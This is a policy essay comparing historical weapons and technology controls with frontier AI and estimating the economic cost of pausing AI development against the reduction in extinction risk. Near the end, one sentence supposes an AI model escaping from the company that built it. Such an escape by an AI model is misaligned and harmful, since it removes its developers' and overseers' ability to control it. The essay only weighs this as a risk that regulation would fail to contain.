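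### Why some controls held

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI on six features that seem to have mattered.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone chemicals | Biologists' restraint | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Partly | No, but the gas shows up in the air | No | Partly. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but not reliably a cluster of a few thousand chips. |
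| Scarce inputs | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly in 1974, no by 2018 | Yes, for now. A few factories make nearly all AI chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs. |
| Few actors | Yes | Few governments, many capable laboratories | Few governments, thousands of chemical plants | Few producers, many users | Yes in 1974, no by 2018 | Yes, at the frontier. A small number of companies train the largest models, but thousands of firms could modify published ones. |
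| Cheap substitutes | Partly, through a nuclear-armed ally | Yes, other weapons | Yes, other weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly. Existing and specialised AI can do much of the useful work, but nothing else offers what superintelligence promises. |
| Military value | Very high | Disputed | Low for strong armies | None | None | Probably very high. The American and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of military power. |
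| Public revulsion | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fear of skin cancer, not revulsion | Little in 1974, strong by 2018 | Weak. Many people fear superintelligence, but many also use existing AI every day. |

A technology's military value and the availability of cheap substitutes seem to explain more about whether past controls worked than visible facilities and scarce inputs do. The first two mainly affect whether a government wants to cheat, while the others mainly affect whether anyone notices. Industry gave up CFCs because it could sell substitutes. The United States could easily give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but still wanted germ weapons, so a weapon's value depends partly on who is judging it.

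Nuclear weapons are the only technology of very high military value that a treaty has controlled fairly well, and that treaty had three advantages. The ingredients of a bomb are hard to make. Many countries that could have built one were under American or Soviet protection and did not need it. The treaty also did not require the strongest countries to give up anything immediately, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to do so.

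The effect of revulsion is harder to assess. It did not stop Assad from using gas, but it did make him deny it, and it helped to produce the threat that led him to give up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. AI does not provoke similar revulsion at present. A disaster could change that, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, but a plan that depends on a disaster is not a very good one.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

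Most designs for an AI inspectorate borrow from the nuclear one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI controls. The comparison is based mainly on AI chips and enriched uranium both being physical, scarce, made in a few very complex plants, and necessary for the dangerous product. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, argued in 2023 that with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved.

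Critics reply that chips are only superficially like uranium. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it with instruments, whereas a crate of chips gives off no radiation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)). Uranium for most power stations is also enriched to only about 5 per cent, compared with about 90 for bombs, so an inspector who finds a large stock of bomb-grade uranium at a power station has found a violation. AI has no such dividing line, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

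Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been able to distinguish banned weapons from similar legal ones. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked much like the legal SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI, where researchers who study the insides of models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept. Inspectors can still compare a record of computation with a legal limit, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger.

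The other big difference is that people can copy a trained model, unlike a bomb, so a thief could spread it worldwide within a day. Controls on chips can still stop a dangerous model from being trained, but they fail if a single forbidden training run succeeds and the model leaks.

A simple bomb also needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1945, and this may matter more than either of those points. It means the IAEA can keep using its figure of 25 kilograms. The computation needed for a given AI ability, by contrast, has been falling to a third each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the figure would drop to about 100 grams in five years, and inspectors would be looking for something the size of a grape. AI inspectors do have one advantage, because hidden chips wear out within a few years and hidden uranium lasts practically for ever.

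The political conditions differ too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If they are right, an AI treaty may have to wait until the United States and China feel equally threatened, and China would see a proposal that froze an American lead much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

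Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it also shows what will not work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. That is true and a good reason to study the history, but it is not a reason to expect an AI inspectorate to perform as well as the IAEA. The comparison is strongest for tracking new chips in the first years of an agreement. It becomes weaker as algorithms improve, and it offers little help with trained models.

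### What so few cases can show

Five cases are too few to prove which features matter. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the five regimes cover at most five of those combinations. An explanation that treats military value as unimportant could also fit the table.

Researchers disagree about whether even the NPT works, despite its nearly two hundred members and half a century of records. Its effect is hard to measure because the countries that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no clear link. In the most careful attempt, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated the chance of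 pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. This is fairly strong evidence that the treaty helps, but a government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the signs that researchers need to match it with a similar country.

The record also includes only the breaches that somebody discovered. If the laboratory director had not defected in 1989, historians might have kept arguing about a suspicious anthrax outbreak, and the biological weapons treaty would look much more effective than it was.

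The cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it would be with AI. Inspectors can visit a site twice a year and miss a weapons programme there. Rivals can make a serious arms agreement in the middle of a cold war, as the Americans and Soviets did over the NPT after China's first nuclear test surprised them both. The five cases are also a favourable sample, because each is a restraint that people adopted. The Baruch Plan, the closest historical parallel to a single international project with a monopoly on advanced AI, never took effect.

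## How much output would restraint cost?

The White House's case against restraint is mostly about winning. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had asked for a slowdown. He also said that the regulation they wanted would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026) reported a milder view from his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, who backed independent observers inside AI companies, similar to bank supervisors, but thought a hostile actor with better AI than America's was a far bigger risk.

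Economists raise a different objection, that the effects of slower growth compound. Even some supporters of a slowdown take this seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to a plan for one, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that preventing technological progress is "historically one of the worst possible bets", because even in small doses it leads to avoidable poverty and deaths.

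The amount of output lost depends on how much growth AI would otherwise bring, how much of that growth a particular rule removes, and how long the rule lasts.

### How much growth will AI bring?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The American economy now grows at about 2 per cent a year.

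The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He reckoned that AI could help with about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, that companies would find it worth using for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of the affected work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

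That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the chatbots of 2023. In 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 other economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. The statement gives no growth figure and all its predictions are conditional, so it doesn't replace the 2024 number. But it suggests that Acemoglu would not apply that number to the AI of the 2030s.

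*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar approach with more generous figures. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, and how much more productive it makes them. Workers using AI on a task produce 35 per cent more in the modest scenario and more than twice as much in the extreme one.

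| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

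Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year, which happens by 2030 only in the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. An economy growing at 4.7 per cent a year would still double in 15 years, compared with an eightfold increase at 15 per cent.

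Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, and they agree that growth theory allows for explosive growth. If machines can replace workers everywhere, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. But for growth to explode, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and AI would have to automate research itself. Companies would also have to invest enough, somebody would have to buy the extra output, and the economy would have to survive AI-driven cyberattacks.

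The hardest condition to meet is probably that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, because they usually spend a smaller share of their money on things once they are automated. Farms became much more productive in the twentieth century, food became cheap, and farming is now about 1 per cent of the American economy. If AI does the same to legal advice and software, most spending will move to things AI has not made cheaper, such as childcare and housing, and growth will depend on those.

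Epoch AI, whose researchers built a detailed model of AI and growth, has instead come to expect explosive growth in a wider range of circumstances than before. Its researchers accept that their model leaves out some bottlenecks, but worry that adding more until growth looks normal would build the conclusion into the model. That worry is fair, but Moll and Imas have a specific historical reason for their main bottleneck, and they have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

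Most economists expect less than either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. When asked to assume that AI would surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists raised their forecast only to 3.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. People who agree that superintelligence is close can therefore still differ widely on how much output a delay would cost.

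A forecast that sounds small can still imply much faster growth. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by "only" 20 per cent, because those industries make up a fifth of the economy. Spread over ten years, that would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the present rate.

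### What a delay costs

An economy that starts at 100 and grows at 3 per cent a year with AI reaches 106.1 after two years. If a rule holds back everything AI would have contributed, the economy grows at 2 per cent a year and reaches 104.0, about 2 per cent less. Once the rule ends, growth returns to 3 per cent, but output stays about 2 per cent lower than it would have been. If AI adds eight percentage points to annual growth instead of one, output reaches 121.0 without the rule and 104.0 with it, a gap of 14 per cent. In an economy of about $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, the smaller gap is worth about $600 billion a year and the larger one more than $4 trillion.

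The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts, for a rule that removes only half of AI's contribution, and for a delay of ten years.

| Growth AI would add each year | Two-year delay, all of it lost | Two-year delay, half of it lost | Ten-year delay, all of it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (roughly Acemoglu in 2024) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 point | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| 2.5 points (the baseline of Moll and Imas) | 5% | 2% | 22% |
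| 8 points | 14% | 7% | 53% |
| 13 points (the top of Amodei's range) | 21% | 11% | 70% |

These figures show how far output would be below its no-delay path when the delay ends. Whether that gap later closes depends on whether AI's gains eventually run out. Suppose AI adds one point a year to output for ten years and then nothing more. A country that started two years late would get its last gains in year twelve instead of year ten, and from then on it would be as rich as if it had never waited. Its total loss over the twelve years would be about a fifth of one year's output.

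Acemoglu's calculation is of this kind, because it counts a fixed list of tasks that AI makes cheaper. The model that Korinek and colleagues use is loosely of this kind too, because a one-off increase in research raises the level that technology eventually reaches but has no lasting effect on its growth rate. Developers could also catch up somewhat after a pause, since chips would improve in the meantime and they could restart with better ones.

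If AI raises growth permanently, the delayed country stays two years behind for ever. At 3 per cent annual growth, a two-year lag means about 6 per cent less output, and at 15 per cent it means about a quarter less.

If AI makes growth speed up year after year, the gap caused by a delay widens. A country two years behind on a path that has reached 30 per cent growth is 41 per cent poorer than it would have been. Growth could speed up like this if AI took over most scientific research and each discovery made the next one quicker. Korinek and colleagues find that this effect would be small by 2030, well under 1 per cent of productivity even in the extreme scenario, because researchers still have to build things and run physical experiments. They say their estimate is probably a lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback.

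### Halting training and limiting use

A halt to new frontier training would leave existing models in use, and companies have barely begun to use them. The figures in Anthropic's scenarios allow a rough estimate of the gains that would remain. By the measure Korinek and colleagues use, AI in mid-2026 could affect about 14 per cent of work tasks, and people used it in about a tenth of the cases where it could help. Suppose developers trained nothing better until 2030, so the 14 per cent stayed fixed, while use spread as fast as in each scenario. In the substantial scenario, use reaches 40 per cent, so AI would affect 5.6 per cent of all work instead of 12. If the gains shrank in proportion, the losses would be as follows:

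| Output in 2030, compared with the same scenario without the rule | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new frontier training, but existing models spread | 0.5% lower | 4% lower | 18% lower |
| No use of AI at all | 1.6% lower | 8% lower | 24% lower |

A halt to training would therefore cost about a third as much as a ban on use if AI turned out to be a minor technology, and nearly three-quarters as much if it turned out to be transformative, because more of the gains would then come from future models.

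The estimate probably overstates the cost of a halt in one respect, because the 14 per cent counts only what people were already using Anthropic's Claude for in late 2025, and the models of 2026 can do more. It understates the cost in another respect, because the two larger scenarios assume that AI will save more on each task over time, and some of that improvement would need better models, which a halt would prevent.

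In an earlier study, TIME reported, Anthropic researchers estimated that the models of 2025 could raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points if they spread through the whole economy within ten years. The researchers based this on conversations with Claude, in which the time savings looked very large. Korinek and colleagues start from field trials and results at leading companies, where the gains per task were about a quarter as big. On that basis, the same models would add perhaps half a point a year.

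### What "AI 2040: Plan A" claims

The idea that existing AI could sustain the economy through a pause has become associated with *AI 2040*, a long scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to open their AI training to each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

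Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the two governments cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together in the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts in every field. Nearly all the growth in the scenario comes from these new models rather than today's systems. Output is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. According to a footnote, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year on average.

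Plan S, a harsher alternative, would ban the creation of new AI models but let people keep using the old ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo guessed that even then the next twenty years would bring a change comparable to the internet. A Semafor columnist wrote something similar in an article about Plan A, and added that it would take more data centres.

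The internet's effect on productivity is a useful benchmark for AI's. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, as companies put computers and the internet to work, before slowing again. A similar effect from AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, more than the half-point estimated from field trials but less than the extra 2 to 3 points in Moll and Imas's baseline.

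The history of electric motors gives some support to the claim that an old technology can go on producing growth. Motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half twenty years later, and most of the productivity gain came after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. But motors were also improving throughout those years, so the example only partly fits a frozen technology. Companies might be slower to adopt an AI model that still makes the mistakes it made in 2026, or they might adopt it faster because there would be no point in waiting for the next one.

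Existing AI could probably support years of growth during a pause, but the pause would still have an economic cost. The very high growth in Plan A doesn't support a halt at today's level, because it depends on models that such a halt would forbid. It also depends on all the conditions that Moll and Imas doubt.

The bills and drafts differ a good deal on this point. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use. The Sanders-Casar bill might force companies to withdraw models that show the warning signs it lists, which would put it closer to the bottom row of the table above. S. 4214, the data centre moratorium, would allow new training in existing buildings while limiting the computing power needed for wider use of AI. A low-cost rule would do nearly the reverse.

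A permanent limit would reduce output far more than a pause would. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared a world that allows only specialised AI tools with one in which AI agents do whole jobs and copy themselves. On average, annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher with agents, and the economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few simulations with runaway growth raise these averages. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points, which would make the economy with agents about two-thirds larger after twenty years.

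Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous AI, so these figures are estimates of the output lost by giving up agents that work as intended. They also overstate the cost of freezing AI at its present level, because today's models are already general and can finish some jobs on their own, unlike the narrow tools in the study.

### Investment and share prices

Even a pause that cost little in the long run could cause a slump, because so much current spending depends on the expectation of better AI. In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, most of it for AI. That is about 2 per cent of American output. The Korea Times puts the whole AI build-out at $2.4 trillion so far.

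If a halt to training cut the four companies' spending in half, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imported equipment such as Taiwanese chips, American output would fall by about $160 billion, or half a per cent. That is less than in an ordinary recession. The bigger danger is debt. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, the analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya points out that leases, loans and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing slowed. If borrowers could not pay, the losses would spread to lenders that have nothing to do with AI.

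The fall in share prices on Monday 14 September 2026 was a small preview of the cost. It came two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and other AI company heads agreed. An index of chip companies fell 5.1 per cent in early trading, and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Some of the losses shrank during the day. Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and its rival AMD down 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

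The companies that buy the chips did better. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day as investors began to pick out companies that could make more money by investing less. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown" and said a slower build-out could eventually help AI companies' profits (Bloomberg, *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*, 2026).

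One day's trading is weak evidence about the effects of a ban. Amodei had asked for a voluntary slowdown, and Trump had already rejected it, so investors may have thought a halt unlikely. A law would probably have lowered chip share prices much more.

Adding the fall in share values to the lost output would also count much of the loss twice, because a share price is mostly a guess about future profits, and those profits are part of future output. The fall matters separately when it makes people spend less now, or when it ruins people who borrowed to buy the shares. A pause would also not be the cause of every later fall. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the forecasting company Capital Economics already expects American shares to drop more than 20 per cent by the end of 2027.

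### If one country acts alone

A country that stopped training while others continued would lose some business to them. Singapore's pause on new data centres shows how quickly this can happen. It stopped approving them in 2019 to save land and electricity, and did not resume until 2022. Johor, across the border in Malaysia, had almost no data centres in 2021 and soon became one of the fastest-growing locations for them in Asia. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because land and power are cheaper in Johor.

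Most of Singapore's economy was hardly affected, because its companies could use computers in Johor. Similarly, a country that banned training but let its citizens use foreign AI would keep most of the gains in productivity, and lose mainly the developers' profits, salaries and taxes. The size of this loss depends on how much of AI's value the developers keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to customers. A few AI companies with no close rivals might keep more. If AI raised output by 8.3 per cent, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario, developers would receive about 0.2 per cent of output at Nordhaus's rate, and about 1.7 per cent if they kept a fifth.

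This reasoning works for Britain or Brazil, which already rely on foreign AI, but much less well for the United States, whose government would not want its companies or army to depend on Chinese models. Trump's remark about winning makes more sense as a point about power than about output.

There might also be less foreign AI to buy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the world would lose more output, and China would gain less, than the usual assumption that business would move abroad implies.

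Research can also move abroad, though not always permanently. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that American research building on the key discoveries fell more than a third below the expected level over the next two years. The research then recovered, mostly through leading universities and work with foreign partners. A limit on funding is much weaker than a ban, and scientists found other money.

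### What earlier restrictions cost

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and economists could then compare Europe with places the law did not cover. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals for European technology companies fell by about 26 per cent compared with American ones. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

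These are large effects for a law that forbade no technology outright. Comparing Europe with America also makes them look larger than they would for the world as a whole, because money that an investor moved from Berlin to Boston counts as a loss to Europe and a gain to America. Venture capital is well below 1 per cent of Europe's output, so the immediate effect on European incomes was small. The loss to watch for is in successful companies that were never started, and it takes decades to measure.

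The GDPR applies to almost every business that keeps records about people. A frontier compute threshold would cover perhaps a dozen companies, so its paperwork should cost far less. A vague law could impose costs on more companies, since investors might avoid any start-up whose product could turn out to have a banned capability.

Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel, because many governments banned farmers from growing them. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender compared countries and crops as the new seeds became available, and found that the seeds raised yields, especially in poor countries. They estimated that bans had limited the worldwide gain to about a third of what it could have been, and that poor countries would benefit most from lifting them. Europe reduced its loss by importing modified soya for animal feed, much as a country without AI training could import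 AI. Poor countries that followed Europe in banning the crops had more to lose, because more of their people farm for a living.

Europe's restriction on genetically modified crops has also lasted far longer than it first seemed likely to. In 1998 the European Union informally stopped approving new ones. It began approving them again in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. If a two-year pause in AI also stretched to 28 years, and AI would have added only one percentage point to annual growth, output at the end would be about 24 per cent lower, compared with about 2 per cent lower after a two-year pause.

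## Is the loss worth bearing?

If a two-year halt removed everything AI would have added to growth, output would end up about 2 per cent lower than otherwise on a forecast of modest growth from AI, and about 14 per cent lower on a forecast of fast growth. Whether either loss is worth bearing depends on how much the halt would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Economists can compare the lost output with the reduction in risk because people already trade money against small risks of death, for instance when they take higher pay for dangerous work.

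### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long society should run a hypothetical AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everybody.

American estimates put the value of saving a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Running the AI for one more year makes everyone who survives 10 per cent richer from then on. If doing so carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1 per cent of future life, which is worth about 6 per cent of future consumption. By this calculation, society should switch the AI on, because the gain is larger than the loss. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the loss rises to 12 per cent and society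 should never start.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption, so the risk eventually outweighs the growth. A risk of 1 per cent a year outweighs it once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, known as *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

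| γ | Years society should run the AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

All three rows assume a risk of 1 per cent a year. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer changes with the assumptions. If the risk doubles, or γ rises from 1 to 2, the gamble worth taking shrinks from 40 years to a very short period or none at all.

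Jones then changed the model so that the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and calculated the highest risk worth taking. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
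| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk when γ is 2 or 3, because well-being then has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives, by contrast, do not lose value as people get richer, and they can be compared directly with extinction risk because both change how likely a person is to be alive next year. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine and little on output.

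Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as the central estimate of γ from research on ordinary economic behaviour. With that value, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 10 per cent for an AI that brings growth but does not lengthen lives. Quartz's *The Economic Case for Slowing Down AI* reports that AI experts surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance of an existential disaster. On these numbers the typical expert ought to be undecided about accepting the risk, and a small change in either percentage would decide the question.

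The calculation has a large gap, because it compares building the AI now with never building it. In the version with longer lives, refusing the gamble means death rates stay at today's level for ever. A pause would give up much less, because it would only delay most of the benefits. Jones accepts that waiting until researchers have lowered the risk may be best. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and growth from sources other than AI, and found that this weakened the case for taking high risks. Correcting a coding error in the original results for pauses made a pause the better choice in some further cases.

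### The break-even point for a two-year delay

This rough calculation assumes log utility. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. A lasting 14 per cent cut in consumption removes 0.15 of a unit a year (the natural logarithm of 1/0.86), or 2.5 per cent of 6. In the fast-growth case, a two-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 2.5 percentage points. In the slow-growth case, the loss is 0.02 of a unit a year, and the break-even point is about 0.3 points.

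This assumes that consumption falls by the same percentage as output, that the gap never closes, that a year of life stays worth six years' consumption, and that AI does not make people live longer. It also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that the gap lasts. If AI's gains ran out after ten years in the slow-growth case, the delayed country would catch up and lose only about a fifth of one year's output in total. With a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, as in Jones's model, the whole future is worth about fifty years at today's value. The break-even point then falls from 0.3 points to about 0.07.

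The risk reduction needed to justify the delay also falls if growth continues afterwards, because richer people have more to lose by dying. At 10 per cent growth, it drops from 2.5 points to about 1.4 with log utility, and to about 0.4 if γ is 2. On output alone, even a country expecting a boom should accept a two-year delay that removed one or two points of risk.

The possible medical benefits of AI strengthen the case against delay. If AI halved the death rate from 1 per cent a year to half a per cent, a two-year delay would lead to extra deaths equal to about 1 per cent of the population. This adds one percentage point to the break-even, more than three times what the lost output adds in the slow-growth case.

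Governments could also spend money on reducing the risk without slowing AI development. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5 per cent of output every year.

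How much to spend also depends on how effective the spending is. In the published version, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, half of what the two-year delay costs annually in the slow-growth case. Spending is better than a delay if more people and computers would speed up safety research. A delay is better if the research takes time regardless of funding, for example because researchers have to watch how one generation of models behaves before they can understand the next.

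### Would waiting make AI safer?

If researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay would cut a 10 per cent risk to 8.1 per cent, a reduction of 1.9 points. That is more than enough to justify the delay in the slow-growth case on output alone, but slightly less than the 2.5 points needed under the strictest fast-growth estimate. A 20 per cent risk would fall by 3.8 points, which would justify the delay in both cases. A 1 per cent risk would fall by 0.2 points, which would not justify it in either case unless the output gap closes.

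Two people can agree on the economics and still disagree about a pause, because one thinks the danger is 1 per cent and the other thinks it is 20 per cent. The rate at which researchers reduce the danger is just as important and much less discussed. If they removed only a hundredth of it each year, a two-year pause would lower a 10 per cent risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason for going slowly that does not depend on safety research. In their model, society learns over time how harmful a new technology is, and some of the harm may be irreversible, so society should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later.

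Suppose a technology would be worth 10 if it proves harmless but has a one in five chance of doing permanent damage worth 50. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of −2. Using it in a tenth of the economy until people know whether it does damage, and then everywhere if it is harmless, has an expected value of about 7. If people could reverse the damage, they would have much less reason to wait, because they could adopt the technology everywhere and drop it at the first sign of harm.

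Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when a technology raises productivity faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly, provided the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. This weakens the common argument that AI should be adopted quickly because it will be so powerful. If AI will be as powerful as its promoters say, the benefits are larger, but so is the damage from a mistake made before anybody understands the technology.

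Unregulated firms would adopt AI inefficiently, because they do not pay for all the damage it causes. A single rule for the whole economy would help but would usually not be enough. Quartz describes a tentative remedy that combines a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. This reasoning supports restrictions on use much better than a halt to training. Keeping AI out of hospitals until it had a good record elsewhere would limit the damage from bad medical advice, but it would not contain a model that escaped from the company that built it.

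Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing development can make the world more dangerous. Suppose existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and some later technology will remove the danger. The total risk is 9.5 per cent if that technology takes 100 years to arrive, and 4.9 per cent if it takes 50. Stopping altogether would be worst, because a small yearly risk that never ends adds up to near certainty.

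Growing wealth is another reason for speed. Richer people care less about extra consumption and will give up more of it to be safe, so existential risk may rise for a while and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In their example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in all technologies raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for two years would lower it by about 0.13 points. That loss counts against a pause, but it is small compared with a risk from AI of several per cent.

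The argument is also weaker for AI than for technology in general. It works best when the danger comes from having a technology, because going faster shortens the dangerous period. But much of the feared danger from superintelligence comes from building it. If building a technology carries a one-time risk, going faster does not reduce that risk, while never building it would avoid it.

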